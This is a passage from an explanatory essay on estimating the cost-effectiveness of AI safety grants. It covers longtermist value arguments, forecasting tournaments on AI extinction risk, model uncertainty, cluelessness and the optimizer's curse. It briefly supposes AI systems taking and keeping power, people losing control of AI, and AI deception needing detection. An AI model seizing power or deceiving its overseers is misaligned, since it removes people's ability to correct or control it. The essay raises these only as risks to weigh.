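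Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that such estimates have no hard quantitative evidence behind them, and they intend theirs as a conservative lower bound. Their probability of catastrophe at least has some support from surveys of experts, whose typical answers run from 1% to 10%. The share of that risk they expect the money to prevent, 1%, is Greaves and MacAskill's own judgement. *Against longtermism*, a critical essay, quotes an earlier draft in which they simply supposed that $1 billion would reduce the risk by 0.001%. The published version reaches the same total by multiplying two factors, which adds no evidence about what the money would do.

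Greaves and MacAskill then multiply the reduction in risk by the number of future people, which they estimate at between 10¹⁴ and 10²⁴. Each $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives on the lowest estimate and a trillion on the highest, compared with 0.025 lives for malaria nets. But with 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe and only 0.001% of that risk averted per $1 billion, they calculate that $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer than malaria nets would. They consider these assumptions unreasonable but accept that others disagree. Some people even doubt that the effect of AI safety work is positive. A comment in *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* questions whether past work on AI risk, apart from building up the field, has done more good than harm. Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be too pessimistic to think that efforts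 to make AI safer are as likely to backfire as to succeed.

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes how much the future itself is worth. He begins with a model in which every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4*v*, because humanity is unlikely to last long. An action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of *v*, whatever the starting risk. A higher starting risk means the action prevents more risk, but it also shortens the future that the action protects, and the two effects cancel exactly.

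If each century is worth more than the last, the benefit grows, but a high risk still keeps it modest. Someone who thinks the risk is high now can conclude that the benefit is enormous only if they also believe that the risk will soon fall and stay low. Thorstad calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis. The table gives his values, in centuries of human life, for cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

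| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk weak. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but it probably wouldn't protect them from hostile AI any time soon. Richer societies may spend more on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model predicts, but the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. One contributor to a forum discussion of the same argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, suggests that Aschenbrenner's optimistic result depends mainly on assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially, and fast enough.

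Thorstad leaves out the reply that matters most for AI, saying that the question is too large for his paper. The reply is that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage all the other risks. Greaves and MacAskill make a related point about AI systems or dictators that take power and keep it for as long as civilisation lasts. If the next century could settle who holds power permanently, it is worth far more than one century in a long series of equally risky ones. But before making a grant, nobody can check whether AI would make the future stable either.

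Thorstad also accepts that some work may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today. The invented programme would easily meet that standard, at about $7 per expected death averted. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure of $10 billion per basis point works out at about $12,500 per expected death averted, roughly three times the cost with malaria nets in Nigeria. A funder who believes the $7 figure can prefer AI safety to nets without taking a view on the far future, but one who accepts the cautious figure has to count future people to do so, and must then answer Thorstad's objections.

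### Can forecasters settle the chance of a catastrophe?

If evidence can't settle the chance of a catastrophe, careful discussion among well-informed people might at least narrow the range of estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and existential risk in general.

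Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, initially with only superforecasters or only experts and later with both. Finally, they saw another team's forecasts and arguments. The organisers couldn't reward participants for being right about 2100, so for long-range questions they rewarded them for predicting other participants' forecasts. They also paid for persuasive written arguments.

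In their final forecasts, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were about 2% and 12%. Months of discussion, with money at stake, barely brought the two groups closer together. If they had disagreed only because each side lacked the other's information, their forecasts should have converged much more.

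The gap directly affects an impact estimate. Replacing the invented programme's 10% with the experts' 3%, while keeping the other factors the same, raises the cost of a basis point from $5.6 million to $18.5 million. Using the superforecasters' 0.38% raises it to $146 million.

The institute reviewed the tournament's forecasts in 2025, when many of the short-term questions had answers. Overall, the superforecasters and the experts had been about equally accurate. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the AI experts.

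This is some reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% less, because they expected AI to advance slowly. But the institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk. Fast progress also settles only the early steps of an argument like Carlsmith's. Good Judgment's superforecasters mostly doubted the later steps, about people losing control of AI, which Olympiad results don't test.

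## What if the model itself is wrong?

Better evidence about the inputs won't make an estimate reliable if the evaluator combined them in the wrong way. *Model uncertainty* is uncertainty about which factors belong in a calculation and how they relate to each other. The calculation for the invented research programme multiplies five factors, so it counts only one way the research could reduce risk, which is by producing a result that AI developers adopt. It leaves out the possibilities that people who train on the programme might do more important work elsewhere, or that a government might write the result into law.

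The calculation also assumes that the programme's value doesn't depend on other projects. Suppose two results are useful only together, such as a method for detecting deception in AI systems and a method for removing it. Two $10 million programmes each pursue one of them, with an independent 10% chance of success, so the chance that both succeed is 1%. Adding their separate estimates gives 3.6 basis points for $20 million. With the other factors unchanged, the correct figure is 0.18 basis points, or about $111 million per basis point. But if someone else has already achieved one result, the programme pursuing the other is worth the full 1.8 basis points.

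Projects can also harm each other. A badly judged lobbying campaign may turn legislators against every group working on the same issue. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation's model divides money among charitable causes, lists such interactions among the effects the model can't yet capture. These interactions may matter most for AI, where several groups try to influence policy in the same countries.

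### When safety work raises the risk

An estimate can even have the wrong sign. Safety research can make AI systems easier to direct, which also makes them more useful and may speed up AI development. A company might also rely too heavily on a new safety technique and release a system it would otherwise have held back. Multiplying five positive factors always gives a positive number, so the calculation can't represent net harm from either effect, whatever inputs the evaluator chooses.

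Suppose the programme has an 80% chance of cutting the risk by 1.8 basis points and a 20% chance of raising it by 5. The expected reduction is then (0.8 × 1.8) − (0.2 × 5) = 0.44 basis points, and the cost per basis point rises from $5.6 million to about $23 million. If the chance of harm were above about 26%, the programme would increase the risk on average. Estimating the chance of harm may therefore be more important than refining the chance of adoption.

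### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a general way to allow for such errors. They point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result is really the probability of the catastrophe if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

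P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The reader's overall probability of catastrophe therefore depends almost entirely on the two one-in-a-thousand estimates.

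One in a thousand is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Spreadsheet audits have found error rates of around 88%. Impact estimates are no less prone to error. Jones, for example, apparently failed to count all ten years of costs.

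Ord and colleagues distinguish between errors in a calculation, in the model it uses, and in the theory behind that model. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the theory was sound but the model was wrong. The designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because the theory was incomplete. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which the planet loses heat, before anyone knew that radioactivity produces heat.

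Allowing for flaws in the reasoning behind an estimate of AI risk raises very low probabilities and lowers very high ones, but has little effect on those in between unless a flaw is quite likely. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the reasoning behind this figure is badly flawed, and that the risk is 10% if it is. The combined probability is then 0.86%, more than double the original figure. The same assumptions reduce Soares's 69% only to 66%, though his figure is for a broader kind of catastrophe.

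Very large estimates of value are also sensitive to the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a grant is 1,000 times as good as malaria nets if the model is right, but only about as good as nets if it is wrong. The grant's expected value is about 101 times that of nets if the model has a 10% chance of being right, and about 11 times if it has a 1% chance. Finding out which chance is closer to the truth would be far more useful than refining the model until its estimate changed from 1,000 to 1,200.

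A second argument can reduce this uncertainty if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Ord and colleagues give the example of a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a dangerous black hole. The analysis gave separate reasons to think that any such black hole would evaporate, that one that didn't evaporate would keep its electric charge and so not be dangerous, and that even a stable, neutral one would grow too slowly to matter. For AI safety grants, a top-down estimate like Sempere's can partly check a five-factor calculation. The check is weak if the same person chooses the inputs for both, as Carlsmith's alternative versions of his argument showed.

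### Spurious precision

A figure has *spurious precision* if its author states it more exactly than the evidence allows. "$5.6 million per basis point", for example, looks accurate to within a few per cent. The invented programme's 90% interval of 0.14 to 24 basis points is wide, but it reflects only uncertainty about the inputs, because the simulation behind it applies the same formula to every set of inputs. Running more draws would show more precisely what the formula implies, but it wouldn't test whether the formula is right.

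All of those draws are positive. Adding a 20% chance of harm makes a fifth of them negative, so the lower end of the 90% interval falls below zero. Kelvin's range for the Earth's age was also too narrow. Its upper end was only twice its lower end, and the true age is more than 100 times the upper end.

In 2023, Rethink Priorities published a model that compared work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. It warned that the model did not account for uncertainty about its own structure, so its ranges would be too narrow. It also warned that representing deep ignorance as a probability distribution can create false confidence, because someone has to choose the distribution's shape and limits, often arbitrarily.

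### A ranking that depends on the best outcomes

The 2023 model drew 150,000 random values for each input. When the simulations included a long future, the average value of existential risk work switched between positive and negative from one run to the next, and stabilized only after billions of draws. The inputs that mattered most were how long humanity survives and how fast it spreads through space. The model's default settings also included a significant chance that AI projects would increase existential risk.

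Running billions of draws removes random noise but doesn't correct a wrong assumption. The model drew each input independently, but Rethink Priorities noted that if projects were more likely to backfire in the same futures in which humanity would have spread quickly, the expected value of existential risk work might be massively negative. It knew of no particular reason to expect this correlation, but few people had looked for one.

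In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations using a newer model. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives a worked example in which a donor has $10 million, counts future generations and gives no weight to animals. The donor can use each fund's ordinary expected value or give less weight to the most favourable simulated outcomes. The "upside sceptical" setting gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, above which the weight falls quickly, to 1% at the 99th and zero at the 99.9th.

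| Fund | Score at expected value | Score if upside sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The first setting sends all the money to Sentinel Bio and the second sends it all to GiveWell, although the donor has learned nothing new about any of the funds. The AI fund's scores also imply that its positive expected value is a small difference between two huge numbers. The best 2.5% of outcomes add roughly 2.8 × 10³¹, and the rest subtract roughly 2.7 × 10³¹. A modest error in either number could make the expected value negative.

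Donors who can't decide between the two settings have to choose how to combine them, and that choice also affects who gets the money. Suppose a donor gives 80% credence to the sceptical setting and 20% to ordinary expected value. If the donor divides the money between the two views in proportion to credence, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. If the model averages the scores, Sentinel Bio gets everything, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still far more than GiveWell's 20,000.

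Rethink Priorities admits that the 97.5th percentile is a judgement call and that another threshold would have changed the results. Its staff also said that the model largely assumes a time of perils, the hypothesis, disputed by Thorstad, that today's high risk will later fall and stay low. They adopted it partly because it makes the calculation manageable and partly because many people who work on existential risk believe it. They called this a weakness, since the risk might stay flat or rise and fall repeatedly. The fund's actual recommendations reduce the effect of such errors by combining 14 sets of assumptions. Five of these, with 30% of the total weight, ignore effects more than 100 years away.

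### One probability or a range?

In the 80/20 example, the evaluator assigned probabilities to the programme doing good and to it doing harm. Some philosophers doubt that anyone has good enough reasons to choose such numbers. Hilary Greaves, who wrote *The Case for Strong Longtermism* with MacAskill, uses the term *complex cluelessness* for cases where someone has some reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable consequences would be better than another's, has other reasons to think they would be worse, and can't tell how to weigh the two.

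*Imprecise probabilities* represent this condition with a range instead of a single figure. Suppose an evaluator thinks that any chance of harm between 10% and 40% is equally defensible. The invented programme's expected effect then ranges from a reduction of 1.12 basis points to an increase of 0.92. Under the common *maximality rule*, a funder may choose any option unless some alternative is better for every probability in the range. Here, the funder may either fund the programme or reject it.

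Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that this rule is in tension with many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. An action's indirect effects may matter more than its direct ones, and they are very hard to predict. Greaves and MacAskill considered this objection but doubted that any reasonable range would be wide enough to defeat their case for AI safety work.

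In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that concern for the impartial good, meaning the good of everyone an action could ever affect, can't justify preferring any action to any other, including AI safety work to doing nothing. His argument starts from *unawareness*. People have never thought of many possible consequences of their actions, or have only a vague idea of them. To prefer an action on impartial grounds, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value. He thinks everyone's understanding of the whole future is too coarse to provide such a reason. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people.

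DiGiovanni sees no reason to assume that the unknown good and bad effects exactly cancel out on average, because discovering one new effect should change what people expect of the effects they haven't discovered. Critics object that people make sensible decisions in everyday life despite being unaware of many things. He replies that people understand everyday situations much better and have a record of success in them, while those trying to improve the far future have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their conclusions.

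A competition in August 2026 attracted 76 essays criticising the argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the three judges did not significantly change their minds and withheld the top prize of up to $50,000. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because the judges were DiGiovanni himself, Mogensen, and Jesse Clifton, who has written on the subject with DiGiovanni.

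Elliott Thornley argued in his winning essay that imprecise probabilities can still rule out options that aren't the best under any probability in the range. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed replacing the maximality rule's yes-or-no verdict with a graded one. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For funding the invented programme instead of doing nothing, this gives 0.10 ÷ 1.02, or about 0.1, which slightly favours funding. Clifton objected that the limits of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy. In this example, raising the highest defensible chance of harm from 40% to 45% makes the result negative.

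In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, West (2026) treats unawareness as a lack of time to work out what known facts imply, and argues that people can then estimate and limit it. This approach seems more promising for overlooked implications than for facts that nobody has discovered.

Gregory Lewis defends single numbers in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2023). He recommends giving a precise best guess along with its *resilience*, or how much it would probably change with more thought or evidence. Someone might give 50% as the chance that a coin will land heads, and also as the chance that it is before noon in a town they have never heard of. A few seconds of searching would move the second figure close to 0% or 100%, but would leave the first almost unchanged. Rounding doesn't convey this difference, and it loses information. If an evaluator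 rounds a 12% risk of famine to 10%, an error of a sixth carries through every later step of the calculation.

Lewis cites forecasting research in which sorting people's probabilities into seven broad groups made even mediocre forecasters measurably less accurate. Rounding to the nearest 10% measurably hurt only superforecasters, though Lewis suspects it hurts everyone slightly and the effect is too small to detect in weaker forecasters. The research used questions whose answers the researchers later learned, so it doesn't show that the second digit of an AI risk estimate contains any information.

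For the invented programme, an evaluator following Lewis might report an expected reduction of 0.44 basis points and add that a month of studying how safety research affects AI development would probably move that estimate up or down by one basis point. A funder could then see that the study might reverse the decision and is probably worth paying for first. If there were no time for the study, Lewis would act on the 0.44 estimate. DiGiovanni would reply that having to choose doesn't give a reason to prefer either option.

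Lewis's advice is more useful to a funder who must divide a fixed budget, because a range that permits every option doesn't help them choose. But evaluators can only guess how resilient their estimates are, and are likely to guess too high if they have never thought of the most important considerations. DiGiovanni's argument is strongest against estimates that count the whole future. A funder who counts only people alive today has far fewer consequences to consider, but must still consider whether safety research speeds up AI development.

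### Writing scenarios and pricing them

Missing pathways are easier to deal with if someone has the job of looking for them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes dividing the analysis of AI risk between two groups. An agency writes a detailed account of one possible catastrophe, and insurance underwriters or similar specialists independently estimate its likelihood and the damage it would do. The agency combines their estimates with those for earlier scenarios and real events, publishes the result, and writes another scenario, so each round adds a possible event that the analysis had not yet considered.

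The proposal builds on an exercise the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. One scenario described a car bomb with radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and gave the wind speed and direction. Insurers had to estimate their losses. Carpenter and colleagues sketch a similar scenario in which a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it through the New York subway.

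They argue that the two jobs should stay separate, and that scenarios should include enough causal detail to show what could have prevented the disaster. That detail would help with impact estimates, because an evaluator has to judge what share of the risk a research programme addresses. The method could also reduce exaggerated fears, since a frightening scenario may look much less likely once a specialist has to estimate the probability of each step.

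So far, the case for the method rests on a mathematical model in which it gives more complete estimates than past events alone. The terrorism exercise is only a partial precedent, because insurers estimate their losses from an attack but not its probability. For AI, the probability is harder to estimate than the losses, because underwriters have no record of similar catastrophes. Detailed scenarios also bring back the problem of multiplying probabilities across many stages. Each scenario is extremely unlikely, so the total probability depends on how many others the writers have missed.

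A funder could divide the work in the same way for a single grant. For the invented programme, one group would describe specific ways the research might raise the risk, such as a company releasing a dangerous system because it trusted the new technique. People with no stake in the grant would then estimate how likely each one is. Their estimates would still be guesses, but the 20% chance of harm would be tied to specific causes that others could dispute.

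## Why does the option with the highest estimate tend to disappoint?

Funders usually compare several projects and support the one that looks best. A project can come first because it is good or because the evaluator overrated it, so the winning estimate is too high on average, even if the evaluator is no more likely to overrate projects than to underrate them. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

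*The best cause will disappoint you*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, gives an example in which intervention A would save 350 lives and intervention B would save 400. An evaluator overestimates A by 100 lives and B by 10, so A appears better, at 450 lives to 410. A funder who chooses A saves 100 fewer lives than expected, and 50 fewer than B would have saved.

### How choosing the maximum creates the error

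Each option has a true value μ and an estimate V. Smith and Winkler use "true value" to mean the expected value that an analysis with unlimited time and money would produce. An estimate is unbiased if the evaluator's possible errors average zero, so that V equals μ on average. The funder picks the option with the highest V, and the disappointment is that option's V minus its μ.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves in one line that the average disappointment can't be negative. If c is the chosen option and b is the option that is really best, then

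V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The left-hand inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the right-hand one because no option has a higher estimate than c. The last expression is the error in the estimate for b, which averages zero because b is the same option whatever errors the evaluator makes. The disappointment is never smaller than this error, so the average disappointment is at least zero. It is above zero if errors sometimes put another option ahead of b. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or on whether the errors are independent.

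In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is negative only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and since the chosen option is worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85. This disappointment grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. It is 0.56 for two options, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. For 30 options it is about 2, according to a passage quoted in the post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

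Equal true values are in one sense the worst case, because even a perfect estimate couldn't separate the options. Smith and Winkler also calculated the disappointment when the three true values are evenly spaced, but a mistake in their simulation made it look much too small. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the mistake.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment, 2006 | Expected disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
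|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The wrong figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes. These figures match the gap between the highest estimate and the true value of the best option, which is a different quantity. When the options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.22, or 0.22 above the best option's value. But the funder sometimes chooses a worse option, so the chosen option is worth only about 0.68 on average, 0.54 below its estimate.

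Smith and Winkler had business decisions in mind, where a manager can compare results with forecasts over many decisions and notice a pattern of disappointment. Funders of AI safety research can't make that comparison, because nobody finds out how much a grant reduced the risk.

### Overrated but still the best choice

In February 2026, titotal simulated a charity evaluator comparing 30 interventions. Their true values followed a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per $1 million. The errors in the evaluator's estimates had a standard deviation of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the evaluator typically overestimated the intervention with the highest estimate by about 50 lives, or roughly 25%. That intervention was still the best of the 30 in slightly more than half of the runs, and was usually among the best three in the others.

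When all the estimates are equally uncertain, as they were here, the funder should still choose the highest one. The essay *How much do you believe your results* explains why using 2,000 imaginary medical trials, in which the treatments' true benefits and the trials' errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. A treatment that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, because half of a high score is typically due to luck. Every other score is halved in the same way, so the ranking doesn't change.

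The curse therefore means expecting too much from the chosen option, which is different from choosing badly. *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on a statistics blog, makes this distinction, as does *Valuing Winners* (2026) for randomised experiments. *Valuing Winners* defines *regret* as the loss from not choosing the best option, so regret depends only on which option the experimenter picks, not on how accurate the winning estimate is. In the example with values of −1, 0 and 1, the average regret is 0.32 and the average disappointment is 0.54. Correcting the estimate after the choice would remove the disappointment but not the regret.

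An inflated estimate can still lead to a bad decision if the funder compares it with something outside the ranking, such as a minimum standard. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) shows that people systematically overvalue any uncertain option they choose because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold, even if they aren't looking for the best option.

Suppose a funder considers ten programmes that each cost $10 million and would actually remove 1.8 basis points of risk, like the invented research programme. They all cost $5.6 million per basis point, narrowly missing Sempere's bar of $5.4 million. Suppose also that the evaluator's estimates are unbiased, but their errors follow a lognormal distribution as wide as the one for the product of five independent factors. There is then a 91% chance that at least one programme appears to meet the bar, and on average about two do. Those that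 appear to meet it have an average estimate of 6.6 basis points, almost four times the true value. The highest of the ten estimates is typically about 5.5 basis points, or $1.8 million per basis point.

The ten programmes are equally good, so this funder loses little by picking one over another. But wrongly thinking that the winner easily beats the bar could lead the funder to spend money on it that would do more good elsewhere.

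### When some estimates are less certain than others

The curse is worse when some options are more uncertain than others. In another simulation, titotal made half of the 30 interventions "speculative", with errors four times as large as those of the other, "grounded" half. Both halves had the same distribution of true values. The intervention with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and the choice between the speculative and grounded interventions with the highest estimates was wrong in about 70% of runs.

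Large errors push some estimates far up and others far down, but a funder who looks only at the top of the list sees the ones that went up. In this model, the highest speculative estimate averages about 390 lives, but the intervention behind it saves about 80. The highest grounded estimate averages about 190 lives, and the intervention behind it saves about 155. A funder who always chose the highest grounded estimate would therefore save nearly twice as many lives as one who always chose the highest speculative estimate.

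*How much do you believe your results* has a similar example, in which 1,000 of the trials have errors three times as large as the rest. These noisier trials produce nearly all of the highest scores. But a score of 10 in one of them suggests a true benefit of only about 1, so a careful director choosing ten treatments would almost certainly choose none of these.

Both examples assume that grounded and speculative options are equally good on average and equally varied, so they don't show that grounded options are better in general. titotal points out that other assumptions would give other results. Someone can be almost certain that buying themselves an Xbox will save no lives, but that certainty doesn't make it a better use of money than malaria vaccines. If the true value of speculative projects varies more, some of their high estimates are justified. An adjustment for the curse therefore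 has to compare the size of the estimation errors with the spread of true values.

Estimates for AI safety projects are far less certain than estimates for malaria nets. If a funder ranks a dozen projects of each kind in one list, an AI safety project will very probably come first, even if none of them is better than nets. The funder may then look for more projects like the winner. Adding more options with large errors raises the highest estimate again, which can seem to confirm that the area is promising.

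### What weakens the effect

Errors that several estimates share cause less disappointment on average than independent ones. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the funder picks it. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the chosen estimate is right on average. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high, and the funder picks it.

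Estimates for AI safety projects share at least one large source of error, the chance of a catastrophe. If an evaluator puts it at 10% and the right figure is 1%, every estimate that includes it is ten times too high, but the projects' ranking stays the same. The shared error therefore matters little for choosing among AI safety projects, but it matters a great deal for choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, because the estimates for nets don't contain it.

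The blogger tested several such changes in March 2026, using errors with a standard deviation of 200 lives for all 30 interventions. In one version, each error was a weighted average of a part shared by all the interventions and a part specific to that intervention. As the shared part grew, the overestimate shrank and the chosen intervention saved more lives. When the errors were entirely shared, the ranking was correct, although every estimate could still be badly wrong. Correlation between the true values had the opposite effect. If the interventions are all about equally good, ranking them achieves little, and which one ranks first depends largely on the errors.

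The effect was also weaker when the true values followed a heavy-tailed distribution, because the best intervention is then often so far ahead of the next that ordinary errors can't change their order. With very heavy tails, the winner's estimate was close to its true value. The shape of the upper tail mattered, but skewing the true values so that most interventions did some good and few did harm made little difference.

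Many people who fund AI safety believe that a few projects achieve most of the good. If they are right, the true values are heavy-tailed, and picking the top estimate is safer than the simplest models imply. But heavy-tailed errors in the estimates make the top option disappoint more. A funder who sees one estimate far above the others can't tell from the list whether the project is that good or the estimate has a large error.

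Subtracting the same amount from every estimate is a poor remedy. The simulated evaluator had to subtract about 350 lives per $1 million to bring the average estimate for the winner down to its true value. Even the best intervention really saved only about 200, and the subtraction caused the evaluator to underestimate roughly 95% of interventions. It also did nothing to improve the choice, because the same intervention still ranked first.

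The curse also persisted when the errors differed in size. When their standard deviation varied evenly across the interventions from 1 to 200 lives, the top-ranked intervention had a median estimate of 321 lives and a median true value of 111.

### When an extreme estimate is a warning sign

The option with the highest estimate can be worse on average than those just below it. This doesn't happen in the simplest models, where a higher estimate always points to a higher true value, even if the true value is less than it appears. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which the most successful performers can be less able than those just below them. Success in the model depends on merit and on how strongly early luck feeds on itself, as when a song sells because it is already in the charts. The strength of this feedback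 varies more than merit does, so the top performers are mostly people who had a lucky start in a setting that greatly amplified it. The highest average merit is found among the "second best".

Liu and Tsay report a similar pattern among 8,297 acts in the American Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to get no higher than about 40 to 45. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects for their next single.

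Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, work out when extreme results stop being informative. In their model, half of the firms have a skill of one and half have a skill of zero, and each firm's performance is its skill plus luck. The table applies the model to two kinds of luck. The Cauchy distribution looks much like a normal curve in the middle but produces extreme values far more often.

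| Performance above | Share of highly skilled firms, normal luck | Share of highly skilled firms, Cauchy luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

A firm that performs above 10 is almost certainly skilled if luck is normally distributed, but only slightly more likely to be skilled than not if luck follows a Cauchy distribution. Denrell and colleagues prove that the share of skilled firms among those above a threshold falls back towards 50% as the threshold rises if, and only if, luck has a *long-tailed* distribution. A distribution is long-tailed if a value known to exceed a very high threshold will almost certainly exceed a slightly higher one as well.

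The lognormal is one of these distributions, but the result doesn't apply directly to estimates that multiply several factors, because the model adds luck to skill, while errors in the factors multiply the true value. Taking logarithms turns a lognormal error into a normal one, so a higher estimate again suggests a higher true value. This may not hold if evaluators occasionally make mistakes of many orders of magnitude, or if some estimates are much less reliable than others and the funder doesn't know which.

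A small example shows the second problem. Half the projects are worth 5, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The other half are worth 4, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. An estimate of 5 comes from the better group 69% of the time, so a project with that estimate is worth 4.7 on average. An estimate of 8 comes from the better group 14% of the time, so a project with that estimate is worth 4.1 on average. A funder who can't tell the two groups apart should therefore prefer a project with an estimate of 5 to one with an estimate of 8.

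The Center for AI Safety's highest estimate, for the NeurIPS social event, is nearly nine times its next highest. An evaluator with time to check only one of the Center's estimates should check that one.

A model can also be generally reliable but wrong about the option it ranks highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model almost perfectly fits past data from randomly assigned treatments. The model predicts a high result for the treatment it ranks best, but that treatment achieves nothing, because the model's error is small on average but large for that treatment. Using one part of the data to test what the other part suggests doesn't solve the problem. An evaluator whose assumptions work well for ordinary research grants could similarly overestimate a project unlike any of them.

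### The winner's curse, regression to the mean and intuition

The older term *winner's curse* comes from auctions. Thaler (1988) suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class of students. The average bid will probably be well below the coins' value, but the winning bid will probably be above it. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described the problem in 1971. When several companies bid for drilling rights on the same land, the one that most overestimates the oil there is likely to win.

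The optimizer's curse affects a single decision-maker who estimates the value of several options. The mathematics is similar when several bidders in an auction estimate the value of one item, and AI safety funding can involve both situations. If five funders independently assess a project and only the most optimistic one funds it, that funder has probably overestimated the project's value, even if the funder considered no other project.

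*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. If an evaluator studied all 30 of titotal's interventions again, the highest estimates would tend to fall and the lowest to rise, whether or not anyone had chosen among them. The optimizer's curse arises when someone acts on the highest estimates before they fall. As titotal notes, an evaluator who has already rechecked the leading candidates has removed some of the error, so a later correction should be smaller.

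Funders who rank projects without using numbers are still subject to the optimizer's curse. It can arise whenever the judgements behind a ranking contain errors, whether from chance, bad assumptions or arithmetic slips. Ranking by gut feeling makes the problem worse, titotal argues, because it adds another source of error. That depends on the funder's instincts, since an experienced funder may distrust a spectacular proposal without calculating anything. But a funder who simply picks the most exciting proposal also selects for error, and has no written estimate for others to check.

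## Can a Bayesian adjustment correct the estimates?

A funder can allow for the optimizer's curse by treating an estimate as evidence about a project's value and combining it with a prior. Smith and Winkler proposed this in the paper that named the curse, and described it as "disciplined skepticism".

### How the adjustment works

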